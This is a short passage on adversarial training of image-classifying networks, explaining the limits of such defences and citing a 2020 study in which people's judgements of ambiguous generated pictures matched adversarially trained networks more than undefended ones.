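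Adversarial training covers changes of up to 4 grey levels around real photographs. The generated pictures lie far outside that range, so these results don't mean that the defences failed at their own task. Adversarial training may still bring networks' judgements somewhat closer to people's. In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues made similar pictures for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When an undefended network and an adversarially trained one classified a picture differently, people's judgements tended to match those of the adversarially trained network.
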